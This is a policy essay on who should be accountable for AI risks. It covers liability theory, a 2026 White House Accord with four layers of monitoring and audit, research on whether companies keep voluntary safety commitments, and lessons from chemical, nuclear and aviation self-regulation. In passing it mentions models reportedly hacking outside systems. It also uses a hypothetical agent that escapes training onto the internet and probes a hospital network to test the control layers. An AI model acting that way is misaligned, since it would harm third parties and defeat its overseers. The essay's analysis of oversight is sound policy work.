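Developers also know the most about their models because they have the training records, test results and incident reports, often months before anyone else sees the model. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, accepts in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that society has little choice but to rely on frontier developers to discover and reduce the risks. If someone must look for a danger before anyone can prevent it, that duty should fall on whoever is best placed to find it.

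*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the legal research institute LawAI, points out that businesses and users know more than developers about how people use AI. A hospital, for example, knows which of its machines must never go offline, but the developer of its software probably doesn't. The developer's knowledge matters most when the harm would be the same in any setting.

A company can also know about a danger and fail to act on it or report it. According to Basu, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

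Ramakrishnan adds that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating risks, because tests can produce damaging results. A company's duty therefore has to include looking for risks, and someone has to check that it has tried. He wants government institutions or neutral experts to have the power to check.

Companies can also act faster than lawmakers. OpenAI's limit for ruling out a security breach is 30 minutes, while a legislature may need years to agree on a rule. An attack on critical infrastructure leaves little time to respond, so the company running the model has to act first.

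However, a company can weaken its rules as quickly as it can strengthen them. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge without needing outside permission. The need for speed is mostly a reason to let companies become stricter. A law could let developers tighten their safeguards immediately but require outside approval before they loosened them.

### Profiting from the risk

Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can read that warning and decide whether the possible profit is worth the risk, but people who own no shares face the same danger without the profit. If it is unfair to endanger others for your own gain and leave them with the losses, the company should pay for the harm.

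But AI also benefits people other than its developers. If an AI model helps a laboratory find a new drug, most of the benefit goes to patients. A developer that received a small part of the benefits but paid for all the harm might withdraw a product that did far more good than harm. This is one reason Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability, under which a company generally pays only if it took too little care.

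However, a company that has to pay for harm can raise its prices. Its customers then share the cost of a risk they benefit from, and an injured person who never used the product still receives compensation. This works poorly for a model that anyone can download for free, because the developer has no customers to share the cost.

Profit is a weak basis for deciding who should prevent harm from AI. A charity that released a dangerous model would have the same duty to make it safe as a company that released it for profit.

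### The cheapest cost avoider

In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that, apart from doing justice, accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain that this total includes the harm, the precautions, the insurance and the cost of running the legal system. In its simplest form, the aim is to minimise *c*(*x*) + *d*(*x*), where *x* is the level of care, *c*(*x*) is the cost of that care and *d*(*x*) is the expected harm that remains. This gives an economic reason for placing responsibility on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can reduce the harm at the lowest cost.

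Suppose attackers using an AI model would cause $50 million of expected harm a year to 1,000 hospitals. The developer could prevent 80% of that harm with a $4 million filter, or each hospital could prevent 80% of its share by spending $20,000 on defences. If the developer and the hospitals all took these precautions, the hospitals' defences would stop 80% of the harm that got past the filter.

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
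|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Developer | $4 million | $10 million | $14 million |
| Hospitals | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Both | $24 million | $2 million | $26 million |

The developer is the cheapest cost avoider here because it can prevent the harm with a $4 million filter. If the hospitals bear the losses, they will spend $20 million to prevent $40 million of harm, which is sensible for them but costs $16 million more than the filter. The developer will install the filter if it has to pay for the harm.

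Courts rarely have numbers like these. Under the test proposed in Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, a court only has to decide which party is in the best position to compare the costs and act on the result. That is often whoever carries out the risky activity, because they know it best. For AI, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses tend to identify the developer. Businesses that use a model can prevent less harm as the model becomes more autonomous and as the developer's knowledge advantage grows. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a growing consensus on this point, with many caveats, but doesn't enter the debate itself.

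Who should be primarily responsible can depend on the kind of harm. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that if a stockbroker breaks securities law while using a general AI model, the stockbroker could probably have prevented the violation more cheaply than the developer. The stockbroker knows the rules and the client, and the developer may know neither.

Making one party pay for all the harm can also remove the others' incentive to reduce it. Suppose that, once the filter is in place, the hospitals could each spend $1,000, or $1 million in total, on software updates that would reduce the remaining harm from $10 million to $4 million. The total cost of precautions and harm would fall from $14 million to $9 million. But if the developer paid for all the harm, the hospitals would have no financial reason to buy the updates. The updates would be worth it to them only if they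 bore more than a sixth of the losses. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, likewise find that dividing a loss may be better than placing all of it on one side.

So the cheapest-cost argument supports making developers primarily responsible for many harms, probably including the worst, but not automatically for every harm involving their models.

### Judging their own case

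A developer should not have the final say on whether its new model is safe to sell, because a fair judge should have nothing to gain from the verdict and the developer gains a great deal if the model is approved. This applies even if everyone involved is honest. A manager who has worked on a model for a year, and owns shares whose value depends on its success, may sincerely find a reassuring test result more convincing than a worrying one.

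The media scholar Dave Karpf applied this argument to Anthropic after Amodei proposed outside evaluators, common standards and international coordination. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which would revise any that got in its way. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks it comes second to the company's commercial ambitions because Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

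A proposal that benefits Anthropic can still be a good idea. A law requiring every developer to do the tests that Anthropic already does would give Anthropic an advantage, but it might also make the public safer. Karpf calls the three steps potentially good ideas, but he objects to letting the company that benefits decide the details.

Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators would solve the problem if the companies invited them in. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator working there with the same skills for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one of those jobs, while one on a similar salary would depend on the company's own backers for the money. Karpf expects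 the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

This is a prediction, and the pay gap would also be a problem for government inspectors. But legal power means that a company can't dismiss a regulator who finds too many problems, the way it can withdraw its invitation to an evaluator.

### Costs that fall on others

Even an honest and careful company may take a risk that is bad for everyone else. In an example from Schäfer and Schönenberger, an activity is worth 100 to the person who carries it out. The right precautions cost 80, and the remaining harm costs other people 30. Someone who does not have to pay for that harm gains 20 and goes ahead, although society loses 10.

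If the company had to pay the 30, it would lose 10 and drop the project, which is a good reason to make companies pay first. But a company can't pay more than it has. If it could lose only 15, it would still expect to gain 5 and would go ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) warns that a single AI failure could do more damage than any victim, insurer or business using the model could absorb. The institute is campaigning for stricter liability, but its point holds for any harm larger than the company's wealth. For such harms, somebody outside the company has to decide beforehand whether the activity should go ahead.

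### A problem no company can solve alone

If ten developers each limit the chance that their models cause a catastrophe to 1% a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Each company can truthfully describe its own risk as low. No company can decide whether 9.6% is acceptable or make the other nine reduce their risk, and competition discourages each from reducing its own. Keeping the total at 1% would require each company to limit its risk to about 0.1%.

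It follows that no company can be responsible for the safety of the whole field, and none can set a limit for all ten on its own. But each company can reduce its own 1% without the other nine, which don't cause it. A company that claims it has no duty to be more careful than its rivals is making the excuse that Thompson rejected.

### Who authorised the risk?

People who face a serious danger should have some say over how large it is. In a democracy, they exercise it mainly through their government, while a company's managers answer to its owners. Managers therefore have no authority to choose the level of risk for everyone.

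Connor Leahy, who cofounded the AI research group EleutherAI and runs the AI company Conjecture, told a conference in London that companies "shouldn't even have to answer" questions that concern the whole of society (Pringle, 2024, *Asking Big Tech to police AI is like turning to 'oil companies'*). He compared AI companies to oil companies, which he does not expect to solve climate change. He thinks governments should stop oil companies from causing it, or at least make them pay to clean it up. Leahy still holds businesses responsible for what people expect of AI, a technology he called "super unreliable" at the time.

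Mascellino reports that an elected government has since told the companies to regulate themselves, under an Accord that President Trump called morally binding. This complicates the argument, because one could say that American voters authorised self-regulation by electing him.

An American president's approval gives companies some authority to decide, but not much. The president can't consent on behalf of people in India or Brazil, who would also suffer from an AI-made pandemic. A government that hands over a decision also has to be able to take it back, which is difficult if it has no agency that understands what the companies are doing. And if companies were the right people to decide, they wouldn't have needed the president's approval.

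### Which claims the arguments support

The table sets each argument against the four meanings of "primarily accountable". A dash means that the argument has little bearing on that meaning.

| Argument | Companies prevent harm first | Companies pay first | Companies take the blame first | Companies judge themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They control design and release | Supports | Supports, if they could have prevented the harm | Supports | – |
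| They know most about their models | Supports | – | Supports, if they knew or should have found out | Supports giving them a voice, but not the last word |
| They can act faster than law | Supports | – | – | Supports, in an emergency |
| They profit from the risk | – | Supports | – | Opposes |
| They can prevent harm most cheaply | Supports, for many harms | Supports, for many harms | – | – |
| They judge their own case | – | – | – | Opposes |
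| They do not bear the whole cost | – | Supports | – | Opposes |
| No company can solve a collective problem | Supports, for their own models only | – | Supports, for their own models only | Opposes |
| The public never authorised them | – | – | – | Opposes |

Someone could accept all nine arguments without contradiction, because the usual arguments for corporate responsibility mostly support making companies the first to act or pay, while the usual objections are mostly to letting companies judge themselves. The more a company stands to gain from a risky decision, the less anyone should trust it to make that decision alone.

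If developers can prevent accidents at the lowest cost, that is a reason to make them pay for accidents, but not to blame them. A developer might have to pay for an accident because it was best placed to reduce such accidents in general, even if nobody there did anything wrong.

### How nuclear safety combines the two

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out this division in its *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006). Principle 1 places the "prime responsibility for safety" on the person or organisation responsible for the facility or activity. For a nuclear power station, this is the licensed operator. The operator keeps that responsibility throughout the life of the plant and can't delegate it, although designers, manufacturers and contractors also have duties.

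Principle 2 requires the government to establish an independent regulator with enough legal authority, expertise, staff and money to do its job. The regulator must be free from undue pressure and must consult the public. Even if the government runs a plant, a separate branch must regulate it.

An operator may start up a plant only after it has satisfied the regulator that its safety measures are adequate, and it must reassess them when circumstances change. The regulator's approval does not relieve the operator of its own duty, so the operator is still responsible if a pump fails the day after an inspection.

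Principle 4 also requires the benefits of a facility to outweigh its risks. The IAEA notes that governments often make this judgement at the highest level, for example when a country decides whether to have nuclear power. This is very close to what Leahy wants. The operator has to run its reactor safely, but it doesn't decide whether the country should accept the risk of reactors.

The principles are a model that countries may choose to adopt, and writing them down doesn't make a regulator competent. AI would also be harder to regulate this way than radiation. According to the IAEA, scientists understand the effects of radiation on human health relatively well, while AI companies still can't agree on how to measure a dangerous capability. A regulator might therefore struggle to judge whether an AI developer's safety measures were adequate. But the developer would face the same uncertainty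 if it decided alone, and it would have a financial reason to be optimistic.

### The UN principles on business and human rights

Nuclear operators usually work under an established regulator, but the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, also cover countries where the law is weak. The principles have three parts. States have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding causing harm and dealing with any harm they are involved in. Victims need access to an effective remedy, such as compensation or an apology.

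In the case of the hospital attack, the state would make and enforce rules against releasing a model likely to enable such an attack. The developer would look for such dangers itself, reduce them, and help to remedy the harm if it had contributed to it. An injured patient would be able to seek a remedy through a court or another body.

Under the UN principles, unlike Leahy's position, a company's responsibility does not depend on whether the state does its job, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous release by pointing out that no law prohibited it. This matters for AI because the technology is moving faster than most legislatures. A company's good conduct also doesn't reduce the state's duty. However, the principles are not legally binding on companies, so they are more useful for defining responsibilities than for enforcing them.

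### What the companies accepted in the Accord

Basu reports that Sacks, the Trump adviser who said the companies were "accepting responsibility", treated the matter as settled. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

Mascellino lists four layers of control in the Accord. The company monitors its models during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The table compares this with the IAEA and UN principles.

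| Duty or power | IAEA principles | UN principles | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| First duty to prevent harm | The operator | The company for its own conduct, while the state protects people from abuse | The company |
| Checking | The operator and an independent regulator | The company's own checks and the state's enforcement | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee |
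| Power to forbid the activity | The regulator | The state, through its laws | No new power for anyone outside the company |
| Help for victims | Left to other rules | The state provides access to remedy, and the company helps to repair harm it caused | No promise of compensation in the reported terms |

Sacks is right if he means that the companies accepted the primary duty to prevent harm, though they had mostly accepted it already in their safety frameworks. The reported terms don't support him if he means that they agreed to pay for harm. But the companies may find it harder to avoid blame in future, because an injured person can point to a public promise that the company broke.

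The outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the agreement creates no new legal requirements. A nuclear operator that adopted all four layers would still need a regulator's permission to start its reactor.

Amodei's description fits the Accord better. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

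## Whether companies keep their voluntary commitments

AI companies had made several sets of promises to governments before the Accord, including one to the White House in 2023 and one at the Seoul summit in 2024. Researchers have since compared those two sets with what the companies published.

### How a promise should work

A voluntary commitment depends on reputation. A company says publicly what it will do and later publishes evidence that it has done it. Journalists, researchers and competitors compare the evidence with the promise. If the company has fallen short, customers, recruits, investors and officials trust it less, and fear of this should make the company keep its word.

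Suppose a developer promises to watch for employees who might steal its model weights. Doing this properly costs $20 million a year, and a scandal over not doing it would cost $100 million in lost business. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding out each year, breaking the promise costs the company $10 million a year on average and saves it $20 million. Reputation alone makes the promise worth keeping only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. (The company would also suffer from a theft, so it has other reasons to keep this particular promise.)

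Any of these steps can fail. A promise may be so vague that nobody can tell whether the company kept it. The company may publish no evidence, or only evidence that makes it look good. Outsiders may not check, and customers who hear about a broken promise may still buy the company's model if it is the best one.

Reputation also holds companies to account unevenly, because critics can accuse a company of breaking a commitment only if it made one. The critics who organised a statement against Anthropic in November 2026 cited the pause commitments it had dropped, a complaint they couldn't have made about a rival that had never offered to pause.

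### The 2023 promises to the White House

Fifteen companies made eight promises to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers and to share what they learned with governments and each other. They said they would protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-made images and audio, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

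The White House created no way to check whether companies kept these commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They looked only at evidence published by the companies themselves by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

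Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the companies' promises, such as a promise to work on "protecting children", which could mean many things.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

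The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and eight companies scored zero, which is surprising because a reward works only if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

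### Missing evidence and broken promises

A company can score zero on a commitment and still have kept it. It might have an excellent programme for catching thieves but not describe it publicly, because that would help the thieves. It might also need a government's permission to reveal what it had told officials. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish information.

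Some companies may also have had little to do to keep their commitments. Several mostly don't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company whose models were weaker than GPT-4 had promised nothing about them.

Missing evidence is much more serious under the commitment on public reporting, because companies had promised to publish this information. Even OpenAI failed two of the seven indicators for this commitment, because the researchers did not find enough published information on its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses.

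Other scores were too generous. The average for labelling AI-made images and audio was 92%, but half of the companies received the points without making models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but these reports also help them advertise the models.

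It is also unclear whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's practices already fitted the promises better. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to know what each company did beforehand or compare it with a similar company that never signed.

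Published documents can also fail to show what companies do under commercial pressure. OpenAI had the best score for 2024, but its executives reportedly later dismissed internal safety warnings. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without adequate security checks. The study would have excluded this evidence even if it had come out in time, because OpenAI didn't publish it.

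### The 2024 promises at Seoul

The main Seoul promise was easier to check because it called for a specific document by a specific date. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

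Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more joined later. The table shows what they had published by about March 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| Something related | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
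| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the twenty companies had delivered a framework of some kind, and the other eight had missed the deadline. Some of the eight may have had a reasonable excuse, because the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added the later signatories to its list only on 7 February 2025, a few days before the summit in France. Mistral did not have this excuse, since it was one of the original sixteen signatories. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute still gave it an F for its safety framework.

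A 60% success rate is respectable for a promise without penalties, but not all twelve frameworks resulted from the Seoul commitments. Anthropic had published its first one eight months before the companies signed. Many of the frameworks were also thin, as their median SaferAI score of 18% suggests.

The companies' second, more demanding promise at Seoul was not to develop or deploy a model if their safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This is far harder to check than whether a document was published, because each company chooses its own thresholds, runs its own tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A company whose model is about to cross a threshold can keep its promise by raising the threshold. Outsiders would see the new threshold in the next version of the framework, but might never learn which test result prompted the change.

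### The four layers of the Accord

The Accord is about a page long, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (the White House now lists his company as SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made both the 2023 and Seoul promises, did not sign.

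President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are complex, although the Accord relies on outside auditors.

The September text gave no deadlines. The companies and the White House's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets them out. To see how the four layers should work, suppose that an agent in training finds a way onto the internet and starts probing a hospital's network.

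1. Internal controls should detect the agent and stop it. They cover what a model can do as well as whether it behaves as intended. Each company has to announce a plan and timetable for its controls by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies write these standards themselves. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there is no date for the controls to be fully working.
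2. An internal team should discover whether the alarm works before an agent escapes, and make sure that somebody repairs it if it doesn't. Each company has until 31 December to form this team. But the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the team the job of helping to "monitor model safety". If the people who run the controls also check them, the second layer adds very little.
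3. An outside auditor or evaluator should confirm that the alarm works without relying on the company's word. Each company has to hire one by 31 December, but Stan notes that no date is set for the auditor to finish.
4. The independent board committee should make sure that managers repair a faulty alarm. The companies "will aim" to have this committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, which is a weaker promise than the others. It could easily meet before the auditor has found anything.

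The third layer has the largest gap. Desai (2026), the CEO of Schellman, which sells AI audits, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an audit, what counts as independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls and ask it to check only a few of them, another could give a team of experts access to everything, and both would have kept the same promise. Desai would profit from stricter requirements for auditors, but without them it is hard to see how a reader could tell the two audits apart.

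### What the Accord leaves out

The reported terms include no penalty for missing a deadline and no duty to publish the auditor's findings. They also include no outside judge of compliance, so each company's own board committee decides whether the company has complied.

Audits affect a company's reputation less if the results aren't published. In the earlier example, a developer had a 10% chance of being caught if it didn't watch for thieves. An auditor would probably notice and tell the directors, but if it told only them, the public's chance of finding out may stay close to 10%, and breaking the promise could still be profitable. The directors might insist on the programme anyway, especially if they feared a lawsuit, but then the Accord would depend on them rather than on public scrutiny.

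Wang and colleagues concluded from the 2023 promises that governments should ask for precise commitments, fit them to each company's business, and make sure the public can verify them. They suggested, for instance, that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they had done about each promise. The Accord is narrower than the 2023 promises and fits its signatories better. The December deadlines also make parts of it more precise, since a company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by a given day. But the Accord has no equivalent of the six-month report.

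### What the signatories have done so far

By early December there was little sign of the four layers in operation. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had formally adopted its charter. The next reported step was the meeting on 3 December, which Semafor wrote "adds heft to the agreement" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). That seems fair, because the companies now have deadlines. However, none of the six appears to have announced hiring an auditor under the Accord.

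Some of the companies already had parts of the structure the Accord calls for. A committee of OpenAI's board was overseeing safety decisions in April 2025, and METR had reviewed both OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies present their existing arrangements as the new layers, they may satisfy the Accord without changing anything. After the 31 December deadline, it will be easier to judge what has changed if each company names its auditor, describes what the auditor can see, and says which arrangements are new.

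According to Faisal, the companies will now communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum. This suits the four signatories that belong to the Forum, but Nvidia and Musk's company were not among its six members and would depend on an organisation in which they had no vote.

### The defence of voluntary promises

The best argument for voluntary promises is that companies can make them quickly. The White House obtained the Accord within months of the break-in at Hugging Face, while Congress was deadlocked. Legislation can also be out of date before it passes. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI, according to Duball. Companies can also revise a promise more easily than a legislature can revise a law, and the same promise can apply in many countries.

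Legislators can then write the promises that work into law. Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice, but California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that cover them, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Legislators had a dozen existing frameworks to look at, which probably made the laws easier to write. A law can also apply to companies that never signed a voluntary commitment.

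Supporters of voluntary promises disagree about whether law needs to follow. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the Seoul promises but said that formal regulation would have to back them up. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) now calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft wants governments to build on existing industry practices. That would suit a company that already follows them, but governments would still be in charge of the requirements.

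The results so far favour Bengio's view. Companies mostly kept their promises to publish a document by a certain date. They gave much less evidence of keeping expensive promises whose fulfilment outsiders can't see, such as protecting model weights. A legal duty to admit inspectors would help most with these.

A voluntary promise can also become an excuse for not passing a law. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and the Accord gives him an alternative to offer people who ask for it. But Congress was deadlocked before the Accord, which is therefore hardly the reason there is no federal law. The signatories could help Congress write a good one by publishing their first audits, which would show legislators which checks had found real problems.

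## How self-regulation has worked in other industries

AI companies' voluntary commitments are only a few years old. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators, aircraft makers and accounting firms have policed themselves for much longer, and their results have varied widely.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged public trust in the whole chemical industry. In the United States, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The main trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

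The codes of Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's self-regulation programme, contained more than 100 management practices but few targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing waste, but the code didn't specify by how much, so using less office paper could count. Each company assessed itself once a year. The trade association could expel members that ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox tested the programme's effectiveness in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

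The researchers studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996. American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, so the researchers could weight each chemical by its toxicity and compare a plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and type.

The companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that stayed out, and then improved more slowly. Members' score for relative emissions improved by 0.045 less per year than non-members', on a scale where 1 is roughly the typical spread between similar plants. In absolute terms, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, compared with less than 2 for members.

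The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so this analysis relied on few changes in membership.

King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. A polluter could join to look respectable, then save money by doing little. Supporters of the programme had expected peer pressure and shared advice to prevent this, and the association held thousands of meetings for that purpose. The association had limited power to go further, partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

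Later research mostly supports the finding on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants and corrected for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

But the same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The contrast with pollution may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If AI is similar, self-regulation should work better against the theft of a valuable model than against misuse that mainly hurts strangers.

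The association later required outside certification and set up a system to discipline members. King thought these changes had helped, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* But later, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification, which became mandatory in 2005, had no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents.

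These results weaken the case that outside auditors would fix AI self-regulation. They also count against King and Lenox's explanation, unless companies didn't take the new disciplinary system seriously. AI has an additional problem. Researchers could show that Responsible Care was failing only because the government records emissions, and there is no similar public register of dangerous model behaviour.

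### Nuclear power: inspection by competitors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at all their plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's detailed history of the change, takes its title from the utilities' shared risk that an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against every other plant.

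INPO's system has several parts:

- Peer inspection. About every two years, a team spends roughly two weeks at a plant. Some of its members work for INPO, and others are on loan from other utilities. They write up each weakness, and INPO checks that the plant corrects it.
- Ratings. Each plant receives a grade from 1, the best, to 5. INPO's president has traditionally revealed the grades to all the utilities' chief executives in a private room, where the head of a company with a 4 has to explain it to the others.
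- Insurance. The utilities' collective insurer can read INPO's reports, and a plant's grade affects what it pays for cover.
- Escalation. If a company doesn't respond, INPO can go to its chief executive and then its board, and can eventually suspend its membership, according to NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

The nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, INPO, has the backing of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant down. King and Lenox cite Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". From 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some staff were sleeping on the job. The NRC ordered a shutdown in 1987. INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

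The nuclear industry improved a great deal. In the 1980s a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible power, and by 2010 the figure was about 91%, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to typically none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because its chief executive presented the figures and the NRC was also demanding changes after the accident. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's Responsible Care research, notes that such schemes are hard to study when almost every company in an industry joins at the same time, because there are no similar non-members to compare them with.

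Nuclear operators also had advantages that AI companies lack. When INPO began, regulation limited competition between utilities, so a company lost little by teaching another to run its plant well. Safety saved utilities money, too. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), INPO's Jeff Place says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

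The utilities also pay a lot for inspection. INPO has an operating budget of about $110 million, and the industry expected to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. By comparison, the Frontier Model Forum's annual revenue was $3 million. INPO does not lobby, to protect its credibility, whereas most of the Forum's directors work in policy or public affairs.

New companies are now testing INPO's model. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. These startups resemble AI developers more than the old utilities do, because they compete for investors and have designs to protect. Gallier (2026) reports in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* that INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some reactor developers so that they can talk at all.

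At the same time, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, partly because its chair has confidence in the industry's own safety culture. That confidence may be deserved, but the industry built this culture under a strict regulator.

### Aviation: a shared warning system and a failed delegation

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made a similar mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

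The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread warnings about safety hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, funds the system, but pilots and other aviation workers send their reports to NASA, which can't punish them. NASA removes identifying details, alerts the authorities to urgent hazards and adds reports to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

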